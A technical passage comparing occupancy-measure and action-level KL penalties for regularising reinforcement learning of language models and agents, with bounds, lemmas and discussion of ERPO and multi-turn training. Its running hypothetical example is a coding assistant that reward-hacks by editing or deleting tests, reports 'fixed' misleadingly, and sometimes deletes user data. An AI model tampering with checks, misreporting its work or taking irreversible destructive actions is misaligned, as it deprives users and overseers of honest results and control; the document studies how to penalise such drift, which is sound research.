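The comparison between these penalties predates their use against reward hacking. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to explain several reinforcement learning algorithms with a single theory. They start from the fact that the return is linear in the state-action distribution, which turns the search for the best policy into a linear program. They then subtract a convex penalty from the return and compare two choices:

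$$D_S = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a) \log \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}, \qquad D_C = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

$D_S$ comes from relative entropy and is the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. $D_C$ comes from conditional entropy and is the KL divergence between the action distributions, averaged over the states the trained policy visits. Neu and colleagues work with long-run averages instead of discounted returns, but they note that the theory extends to discounted occupancy measures.

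Both formulas use $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ as the weight, so the action penalty also depends on which states the trained policy visits. The two penalties differ only in the quantity being weighted. If the trained and reference policies act identically in a tampered repository, the action penalty adds nothing for time spent there, even if the reference policy almost never reaches it. The occupancy penalty also accounts for the difference in how often the two policies reach it.

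The best policies also take different forms. With a penalty coefficient of $1/\eta$, they are

$$\mu^*(s,a) \propto \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{\eta A(s,a)} \quad\text{for } D_S, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta A(s,a)} \quad\text{for } D_C.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much an action gains relative to the value of the state. Its values depend on which penalty we use. The occupancy penalty reweights how often each state-action pair occurs, while the action penalty reweights the probabilities of actions within each state. The second formula has the same form as the best policy under the usual RLHF objective, with the advantage in place of the reward.

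The action penalty is easier to use in practice. A training program can compute $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ directly from the two models' outputs and subtract it from the reward at each step. The occupancy penalty also depends on how often each policy reaches the state, which neither model outputs.

Earlier algorithms used both penalties as trust regions, with the previous policy as the reference. Neu and colleagues show that Relative Entropy Policy Search (2010) uses the relative entropy of state-action distributions, and that TRPO approximates the corresponding method for conditional entropy. They also show that an exact version of TRPO converges to the optimal policy.

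The theory covers only convex penalties. Neu and colleagues prove that the action penalty is convex as a function of the state-action distribution. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, call this penalty the Kakade divergence and show that it is generally not convex as a function of the policy. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, give a discounted version of the underlying identity, assuming that an episode can start in any state.

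In the tampering example, a policy that always tampers on its first turn has an averaged action KL of 0.138 nats, and the reference policy has 0. If we toss a coin on every turn to decide which policy acts, the mixture has an averaged action KL of 0.108 nats. This is above 0.069, the average of the two policies' values, so the penalty is not convex under this kind of mixing. If we instead toss the coin once per session, the mixture's occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, and the penalty for that occupancy measure is 0.022 nats.

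### How far apart the two penalties can be

Since $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the log-ratio of two occupancy measures splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} = \log\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Averaging over the trained policy's occupancy measure gives the chain rule for occupancy KL:

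$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi(s,a) \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a))}_{\text{occupancy KL}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi(s) \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s))}_{\text{state KL}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))\big]}_{\text{averaged action KL}}.$$

The state KL cannot be negative, so the occupancy KL is at least as large as the averaged action KL.

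For an upper bound, Moulin and Neu use the fact that a policy can only get to a state by starting there or by moving there from another state-action pair. The state occupancy measure therefore satisfies the flow equation

$$\mu_\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu_\pi(s,a).$$

For the trained assistant, the share of time with intact tests is 0.02 from the start of the session plus 0.98 × 0.495 from earlier code edits, which gives the correct total of 0.505.

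In this equation, a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the state occupancy measure comes from the starting distribution $\mu_0$, and the rest comes from applying the environment's transition rule to the state-action occupancy measure. The proof then takes three steps.

1. The KL divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. Both policies have the same starting distribution, so that part contributes nothing. The state KL is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the KL divergence between the distributions that the transition rule produces.

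2. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same random rule cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The transition rule is the same for both policies, so the state KL is at most $\gamma$ times the occupancy KL.

3. Substituting this into the chain rule shows that the occupancy KL is at most $\gamma$ times itself plus the averaged action KL. We then subtract the $\gamma$ term from both sides and divide by $1-\gamma$.

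Writing $\bar{K}$ for the averaged action KL, we get

$$\bar{K} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\bar{K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The upper limit is itself an action penalty. By the definition of the occupancy measure,

$$\frac{\bar{K}}{1-\gamma} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

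which is the discounted sum of the action KL over an episode. The occupancy KL therefore always lies between the averaged action KL and the summed action KL.

In the tampering example, the two policies differ by 0.041 nats when the tests are intact, and the trained policy spends about half of its time in that state, so the averaged action KL is 0.021 nats. Adding the state KL of 0.847 gives an occupancy KL of 0.868. The summed action KL is 50 times the average, or 1.038. The occupancy KL is therefore 42 times as large as the averaged action KL but 16% smaller than the summed action KL.

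How weak an action penalty looks next to an occupancy penalty thus depends heavily on whether we average or sum it. The two versions differ by a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Laidlaw and colleagues write the RLHF penalty in its averaged form, so using the same coefficient for both penalties would put the action penalty at a disadvantage. They avoided this in their experiments by trying a range of coefficients for each penalty.

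The same bounds limit the change in return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL to differences in probability, gives

$$\left|J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

An occupancy KL of 0.868 nats means the return can fall by at most 0.66. In the example, it falls by 0.45. The summed action KL gives a looser limit of 0.72, so penalising it also restricts how much true reward the policy can lose.

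### When the whole response is one action

In a contextual bandit the discount factor is 0, so $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{K}/(1-\gamma)$ are the same number. The occupancy KL lies between them and must equal both. In their Lemma A.6, Laidlaw and colleagues prove the same for every $f$-divergence, a family of divergences of the form

$$D_f(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f(u_x), \qquad u_x = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

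where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(u) = u^2 - 1$ gives chi-squared.

With a discount factor of 0, only the first step counts. The probability of a prompt $s$ and response $a$ is then $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mu_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The prompt's probability is the same for both policies, so it cancels from the ratio:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} = \frac{\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu_0(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

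Every $f$-divergence depends only on this ratio and on the distribution over which we average. We can average over prompts first and then over the reference policy's responses, which gives

$$D_f(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_0}\Big[D_f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose half of the coding assistant's prompts contain a failing test and training has raised its test edits on those prompts from 10% to 90%, while leaving its responses to the other prompts unchanged. The chi-squared divergence is 7.11 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 3.56. We can also calculate it from the occupancy measures. Test edits account for 0.45 of the trained policy's total, with a ratio of 9. Code edits on the same prompts account for 0.05, with a ratio of 0.111, and the remaining 0.5 has a ratio of 1. This gives

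$$0.45 \times 9 + 0.05 \times 0.111 + 0.5 \times 1 - 1 \approx 3.56.$$

Because of this equivalence, Laidlaw and colleagues tested only action penalties in their RLHF experiments, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether occupancy measures work better.

The equivalence also requires the occupancy measure to include actions. Laidlaw and colleagues define a state-only version for environments where the reward depends only on the state. In a contextual bandit the state is the prompt, and both policies receive the same prompts, so the divergence between their state occupancy measures would be zero however much their responses differed.

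### When each token is an action

We can also treat the response as an episode in which each token is an action and the state is the text so far. The discount factor is then above 0, so the previous argument no longer applies. The state also depends on the policy, because each token the policy generates becomes part of the next state.

Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.7 that the two KL penalties still coincide under two conditions. The environment must be deterministic, with one starting state and one possible next state after each action, and exactly one sequence of actions must lead to each state. Text generation from a single prompt meets both conditions, because adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, and every prefix contains, in order, the tokens that led to it.

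A prefix $s$ of $t$ tokens can only occur at step $t$. Its occupancy is therefore a discount factor multiplied by the probabilities of the tokens:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t \prod_{i=0}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the same for both policies and cancels from their ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} = \sum_{i=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

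To get the occupancy KL, we average this over the trained policy's occupancy measure. The log-ratio of token $i$ appears in the sum for its own step and in the sum for every later step. Its total weight is therefore

$$\sum_{t=i}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t = \gamma^i.$$

Averaging each log-ratio over the next token turns it into the KL divergence at that prefix, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

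This is the summed action KL, so the occupancy KL is at its upper bound. It equals the averaged penalty only after we divide by $1-\gamma$, which is why the lemma leaves out that factor. The lemma assumes a single prompt, but the result extends to a whole dataset because the text so far includes the prompt, whose probability cancels as before.

We can check this with a two-token response. The coding assistant first writes "code" or "test" to say what it changed. The reference policy writes "test" 20% of the time and the trained policy 50%. After "code", both policies always write "fixed". After "test", the assistant writes either "fixed", which is misleading, or "edited", which is honest. Here the reference policy writes "fixed" 50% of the time and the trained policy 80%.

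Let $\gamma = 0.5$, so that the first token accounts for half of the occupancy measure. The second token and the finished response account for the other half, and the table combines them because they have the same ratio.

| Text | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio | Trained × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "code", first token | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.470 | −0.118 |
| "test", first token | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.916 | 0.229 |
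| "code fixed" | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.470 | −0.118 |
| "test fixed" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.386 | 0.277 |
| "test edited" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to an occupancy KL of 0.271 nats.

For the summed action KL, we need the divergence at each prefix. It is 0.223 nats for the first token, 0 after "code" and 0.193 after "test". The trained policy writes "test" half the time, and the discount factor halves the second token's contribution. The sum is

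$$0.223 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.193) \approx 0.271,$$

which matches. The averaged action KL is half of this, 0.136 nats.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the result approaches $0.223 + 0.096 \approx 0.320$ nats (allowing for rounding), which is the KL divergence between whole responses and also the value we get by treating the response as a single action. The action and occupancy penalties therefore agree whether we model the response as one action or as many, but the two approaches give the same number only when later tokens are not discounted.

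A training program can compute this penalty correctly and still not follow its gradient. The occupancy KL and the summed action KL are the same function of the policy, so they have the same full gradient, including the part that comes from changes in how often the policy reaches each prefix. Programs that put token-level penalties in the loss omit that part, so they do not train against the occupancy KL, even in the single-turn case. A program that puts $k_1$ in the reward and credits each token with later penalties does train against it, apart from any difference in discounting.

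The second condition of the lemma rarely holds outside text generation. In the tampering example, a session that tampers on turn 3 and one that tampers on turn 30 both reach the same merged state, which is why the occupancy KL was only 0.868 nats. If the state recorded every earlier edit, the lemma would apply and the occupancy KL would rise to 1.038 nats. Replies from users and tools are often random, which violates the lemma's first condition. The proof also depends on the logarithm turning a product into a sum, so it does not apply to the chi-squared divergence.

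### A penalty on the likelihood of prompts

Environment-Regularized Policy Optimization (ERPO) appears to contradict the claim that state distributions add nothing in single-turn training. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), who introduce it in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, argue that the usual KL penalty restricts the model's responses but lets its input side drift. ERPO removes the penalty on responses and adds one on what they call the policy-induced query distribution. This new penalty might seem to be the state KL term in the chain rule, which the usual penalty omits.

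A language model assigns a probability to any text, including the prompts it receives. For a prompt $q$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Zhou and colleagues define

$$\rho_\theta(q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. They penalise the KL divergence between $\rho_\theta$ and the corresponding distribution $\rho_{\theta_0}$ for the model before reinforcement learning. They call this penalty Query-KL.

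$\rho_\theta(q)$ is the probability that the model would generate the prompt $q$ itself. During training, prompts come from a dataset, and Zhou and colleagues state that the prompt distribution stays fixed in their experiments. The probability the model assigns to a prompt may increase tenfold, but that prompt is still sampled just as often. The state occupancy measure is therefore the same for both policies, so the true state KL is zero throughout training.

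Query-KL can therefore be zero when the occupancy KL is positive, and vice versa. Suppose every prompt contains a failing test, and training raises the share of test edits from 10% to 90% without changing the probability the model assigns to the prompts. The occupancy KL is then 1.76 nats and Query-KL is zero. If training instead changed the probability of the prompts without changing the responses, Query-KL would be positive and the occupancy KL would be zero. Query-KL would measure a difference in states only if the model generated its own prompts.

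ERPO estimates Query-KL by applying a formula like $k_3$ to prompts from the dataset. This formula gives the correct KL divergence on average only if the prompts are sampled from $\rho_\theta$, and these are not. Its value is still smallest when a prompt's likelihood has not changed, so in practice the penalty keeps the model's likelihood of the training prompts close to its initial value. This can affect the responses indirectly, because the same parameters determine both the prompt likelihoods and the responses.

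ERPO also multiplies the training signal for each prompt by a fixed weight, which is larger for prompts to which the original model assigns higher probability. The weight uses the log-probability of the whole prompt, so it tends to favour short prompts. It does not measure any distance between the two policies.

Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 8,500 mathematics problems for 240 steps. They compared ERPO with GRPO and its usual KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.01 for both methods. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, where a higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random. Averaged across these benchmarks and temperatures, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 27.4% with GRPO and 33.6% with ERPO.

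They also tested the two parts of ERPO separately on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent separately for temperatures up to 1.0 and temperatures from 1.2 to 1.5.

| Model and method | Up to 1.0 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 68.8 | 12.5 |
| 7B, GRPO with prompt weights | 76.1 | 23.8 |
| 7B, GRPO with Query-KL instead of the usual penalty | 80.9 | 38.0 |
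| 7B, ERPO | 78.7 | 37.9 |
| 7B, GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 75.2 | 39.8 |
| 7B, ERPO, 16 responses per prompt | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| 32B, GRPO | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| 32B, ERPO | 84.6 | 82.8 |

Query-KL accounts for most of the improvement, and it works slightly better without the weights at temperatures up to 1.0. At those temperatures, the advantage over GRPO shrinks from 9.9 to 2.6 points with 16 sampled responses per prompt instead of 8. Most of the remaining benefit is at temperatures above 1.0, the temperature used in training.

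Query-KL restricted the responses less than the usual penalty. When it was the only penalty, the measured KL divergence between the policies' responses rose from 0.06 to 0.10, while Query-KL fell from 0.97 to 0.004. Zhou and colleagues report that training failed to converge without any KL penalty, so Query-KL seems to stabilise the model. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, GRPO began to deteriorate after about 400 steps, first at high temperatures and then at all temperatures. ERPO declined less but could still collapse.

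The main experiments stopped at step 240, which probably increased ERPO's advantage. In one set of measurements, GRPO's accuracy on evaluation problems fell from 73.6% at step 200 to 58.4% at step 240, while ERPO's barely changed, from 78.6% to 78.4%. ERPO's lead therefore grew from 5 to 20 points in those 40 steps.

Zhou and colleagues describe GRPO's late fall in evaluation accuracy as reward hacking, because its accuracy on the training problems remained at 76.7%. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term more narrowly, requiring the true reward to fall below that of the starting policy. The model's evaluation accuracy was 31.2% before training and was still well above that after the fall.

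## How the two penalties separate over several turns

Over several turns, an assistant's earlier actions help determine what it reads next. Even so, if the state records the whole session, the discounted occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs, even when users and tools reply at random. The two penalties differ if the state leaves out part of the history, if a program averages the action KL over turns, if the penalties give early and late turns different weights, or if the divergence is not KL.

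### What the model writes and what comes back

In a dialogue, the model writes a message and the user replies. In a session with tools, the model writes a command and a computer returns the output. The notation of Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, fits both cases. A session is a sequence

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

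where $o_0$ is the task, $a_t$ is everything the model writes on turn $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the environment returns. For the coding assistant, $o_0$ might be a user's report of a failing test, $a_0$ some reasoning followed by a command that opens the test file, and $o_1$ the contents of that file. The full-history state at the start of turn $t$ is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. The model draws $a_t$ from $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the environment then draws $o_{t+1}$ from $P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$.

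Each turn contains many tokens, but the environment responds only after the turn is complete. The KL divergence for a turn is therefore the expected sum of its token-level KLs, as for a single response. Ren and colleagues also give a reason to treat the turn as the main unit. They examined a critic, a network that predicts the final reward as a session unfolds, over 2,048 sessions of a search agent. In the median session, 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions was between turns rather than within them.

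A language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including tokens it did not write. If a training program applied the token-level KL formula to the whole transcript, it would also compare the two models' probabilities for the tool output. Suppose a test run prints "1 failed". The trained model gave that line a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, so its log-ratio is 0.69 nats. But the test program wrote the line, and it would have printed it just as often if the reference policy had taken the same actions. On average, a reply $o$ that stays in the penalty adds

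$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim P_{\mathrm{env}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o \mid h, a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid h, a)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{env}} \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{env}} \parallel \pi).$$

This term is positive when the trained model predicts the tool's output better than the reference model does. A penalty that included it would discourage the model from learning how its tools behave. Such a penalty would also depend on the likelihood of text the model did not write, much as Query-KL does for prompts.

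Training programs avoid this with a mask, which multiplies each token's term by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 otherwise. *ICPRL* (2026), a method for training models on interactive physical tasks, uses one in an objective with a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, leaves the returned rows out of the loss but keeps them in the context, since later turns depend on them. Without the mask, the model would learn to reproduce the database's contents. Verma recommends building the mask segment by segment during the session and stopping the program if the mask has the wrong length or excludes every token.

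Otherwise, the objective is much the same as for a single turn. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, subtract the sum of the action KLs over all turns from the score of the finished session. They describe masking as the main change their training method needs when a model uses tools.

### Why random replies cancel

With a full-history state, the occupancy of a history and the action that follows it is a product of the model's choices and the environment's replies:

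$$\mu_\pi(h_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\, \mu_0(o_0) \prod_{i=0}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{i+1} \mid h_i, a_i).$$

The reference policy's occupancy has the same form, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\pi$. The discount factor, the task and the replies contribute the same factors to both, so they cancel from the ratio:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(h_t, a_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(h_t, a_t)} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

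Suppose the coding assistant edits the test, the tests pass, and the assistant reports success. The reference policy edits the test 10% of the time and reports success after a pass 50% of the time. The trained policy edits the test 90% of the time and reports success after a pass 80% of the time. If the tests pass 70% of the time after this edit, the session has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035 under the reference policy and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 under the trained policy, so it is 14.4 times as likely under the trained policy. If the tests are unreliable and pass only 20% of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.010 and 0.144, but the ratio is still 14.4.

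The logarithm turns the product of action ratios into a sum, and the rest of the single-turn argument goes through unchanged. The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

This is the equality in Lemma A.7, which Laidlaw and colleagues prove only for deterministic environments. However, it requires only that each state have exactly one history of earlier states and actions leading to it, which is always true when the state contains the whole transcript. Random replies therefore do not separate the summed action KL from the discounted occupancy KL.

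*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related result without discounting. In an environment with random replies, the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole sessions equals the expected sum of the action KLs at each turn. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the cancellation to build a training loss. It starts from a penalty on occupancy measures, which would normally require knowing how the environment behaves. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the loss contains only the two models' action probabilities.

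Information hidden from the assistant does not affect the cancellation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) models agents in an environment whose true state includes database contents and user preferences, which the agent does not observe directly. Both policies choose actions from the visible history alone, so given the same history and action, any particular reply has the same probability under either policy. The cancellation would fail if the simulated user were a copy of the model being trained, because the user's replies would then change along with the policy.

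Some methods do need a deterministic environment. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that running the same code always gives the same output, so the probability of a whole session equals the probability of the text the model wrote. The paper needs this assumption because it analyses the entropy of whole sessions, which depends on the probabilities themselves and not on a ratio between policies.

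The environment still affects the size of the penalty, but it changes both penalties by the same amount. For instance, if the two policies differ only after a failing test, the KL depends on how often tests fail. The environment also restricts which occupancy measures a policy can achieve. A formula that gives more weight to high-reward sessions may favour those in which an unreliable test happens to pass, which no policy can bring about. Shi and colleagues accept that their loss is only an approximation in such cases.

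### When different histories lead to the same state

Merging histories breaks the equality. Let $\phi$ be a rule that assigns each history $h$ to a merged state $s = \phi(h)$, such as the current contents of the repository. The occupancy of a merged state adds up the occupancies of all the histories that lead to it:

$$\mu_\pi(s) = \sum_{h:\, \phi(h) = s} \mu_\pi(h).$$

The environment's probabilities no longer cancel, because a ratio of two sums is not a product of action ratios. We can still say which way the divergence moves. Merging is a way of processing the histories, and by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase any $f$-divergence:

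$$D_f\big(\mu_\pi(s) \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big) \le D_f\big(\mu_\pi(h) \parallel \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)\big).$$

For KL, the two sides are equal only if all the histories that lead to the same merged state have the same probability ratio. Otherwise, merging the histories removes part of the measured difference between the policies. The same inequality holds if we include actions on both sides.

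At the same coefficient, an occupancy KL penalty on merged states is never larger than a discounted sum of action KLs. It may be better in one respect, because it can leave out changes in behaviour that don't affect the state. Developers can then use a larger coefficient to penalise the changes that do.

Suppose the coding assistant can read a file with either of two commands that print the same contents. The reference policy uses the first command 90% of the time and the second 10%, and training reverses these proportions. The action KL is 1.76 nats, as it was when training reversed the choice between editing the code and editing the test. Neither command changes the repository, so the divergence between the distributions of repository states is zero.

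Now suppose training leaves the reading commands alone but raises the chance that the assistant deletes the tests on this step from 0.1% to 5%. The action KL is

$$0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence between the repository states after the step is also 0.15 nats, because we can tell from the repository whether the assistant deleted the tests.

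| Change in behaviour | Action KL | KL between repository states |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to an equivalent reading command | 1.76 | 0 |
| Deleting the tests 5% of the time | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The action penalty is about twelve times as large for the harmless switch as for the extra deletions, whatever the coefficient. The penalty on repository states is zero for the switch, and for the deletions it is at least as large as the action penalty.

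This works only if the penalty leaves out the text of the commands. A penalty on pairs of repository and command would still register the switch, since an occupancy KL that includes actions is at least as large as the averaged action KL. Developers can compare states alone, which Laidlaw and colleagues justify for rewards that depend only on the state, or record what a command does instead of how the model wrote it. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses merged states to assign credit to steps, separates the model's response from the action that the environment executes. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) removes differences in capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, then matches the result to the actions the environment allows. This method would still treat two reading commands with different names as different actions,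 unless the environment listed them as one.

A merged state can also reduce the occupancy KL when the policies differ only temporarily. Suppose the assistant fixes two files and stops, and $\gamma = 0.98$. The reference policy starts with the first file 90% of the time and the trained policy 10%. With a full-history state, the occupancy KL is 1.76 nats, because every later state contains the order of the edits. If the state is only the repository's current contents, the policies differ only on the first two steps. These account for about 4% of the discounted time, so the occupancy KL falls to 0.07 nats, even with the actions included.

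Changes in wording contribute most to the summed action penalty. If training shifts the assistant's phrasing by 0.01 nats per token, at 300 tokens a turn this adds 3 nats per turn and 150 nats over fifty turns, about a thousand times what the extra deletions add. A summed penalty strong enough to discourage those deletions would therefore hold the phrasing almost fixed. Averaging the penalty over tokens would not help, because it would shrink both contributions in the same proportion.

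### Small changes over long sessions

The usual argument for occupancy measures is that small changes add up. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, points out that agents' environments often keep a state of their own, so some actions are irreversible. Suppose the coding assistant can permanently delete a user's data, and training raises the chance that it does so from 0.1% to 1% per turn. After the deletion, the policies from before and after training behave identically.

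On each turn before the action, the action KL is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}.$$

In a 50-turn session, the trained policy starts an average of 39.5 turns with the data not yet deleted, so the summed action KL is about 0.56 nats. The chance that the assistant deletes the data at some point rises from 4.9% ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) to 39.5% ($1 - 0.99^{50}$).

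The table compares this with a 200-turn session. The last row gives the KL divergence for a merged state that records only whether the assistant has deleted the data by the end.

| | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion, reference | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| Chance of deletion, trained | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| Averaged action KL | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Summed action KL | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| KL for the final merged state | 0.55 | 1.11 |

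The averaged action KL is tiny in both cases, and it falls by almost half in the longer session even though deletion becomes far more likely. Turns after the deletion add nothing to the sum but still count in the average. A penalty that averages over turns would therefore be a poor safeguard here, unless developers raised the coefficient in proportion to session length.

The summed action KL does reflect the danger. It is slightly larger than the KL divergence for the final merged state because it also depends on when the assistant deleted the data, which the merged state does not record. For this kind of failure, a developer who already sums the action KL gains almost nothing by switching to occupancy measures with the same divergence. With KL, the cliff-road example from Laidlaw and colleagues is therefore an argument against averaging the action penalty.

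The penalties can also weight turns differently. In the equality for full-history states, both use the same discount factor. But agent training often leaves rewards undiscounted, and a plain sum of action KLs then gives every turn a weight of 1. Comparing this sum with an occupancy penalty requires an undiscounted occupancy measure. Ren and colleagues define one for each turn, as the distribution of histories at the start of that turn.

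If we include the action on each turn and average the resulting divergences over a session of $T$ turns, the action KL on turn $t$ has a weight of

$$\frac{T - t}{T}, \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1.$$

A choice on the first turn stays in the history for the whole session, so it affects all $T$ divergences, while a choice on the last turn affects only one. Over 50 turns, the weights therefore fall from 1 to 0.02. In the data-deletion example, the occupancy KL with these weights is 0.31 nats, compared with 0.56 nats for the unweighted sum.

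The lower weight on late turns could matter because an assistant often uses its last message to report what it did. If training shifts the distribution of that message by 1 nat, the summed action KL rises by 1 nat and this occupancy KL by 0.02. An occupancy measure that treats the finished session as lasting indefinitely would give the message more weight, about 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.98$. The training loss of Shi and colleagues also gives early turns more weight than late ones.

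With divergences other than KL, the two penalties differ even if the state records everything and both penalties weight turns in the same way. The environment's probabilities still cancel from the ratio, but only the logarithm turns the product of action ratios into a sum. Suppose a session consists of two separate failing tests, and training has raised the chance of editing each test from 10% to 90%. The chi-squared divergence is 7.11 for each choice, so the sum is 14.2. The chi-squared divergence between the full histories is $8.11^2 - 1$, or about 65, and it grows much faster with session length than the sum does.

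### Who decides what counts as the same state

A language model's input does not include a merged state, so researchers have to define one. Those who train agents already do this for another purpose, which is to compare different actions taken in the same situation and find out which ones led to success. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) finds situations that recur across several attempts at a task. For example, two attempts in a simulated online shop may reach the same page of search results.

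The rules for matching states vary. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* requires an exact match on either an identifier supplied by the environment or the lightly tidied text of the observation. *STAPO* (2026) uses exact matches for structured observations but also merges free-text observations that are similar enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents for dialogues such as restaurant bookings, the merged state contains four items that the researchers chose: the type of service the user wants, the action still to be done, the details the agent knows, and the outcome of the last tool call.

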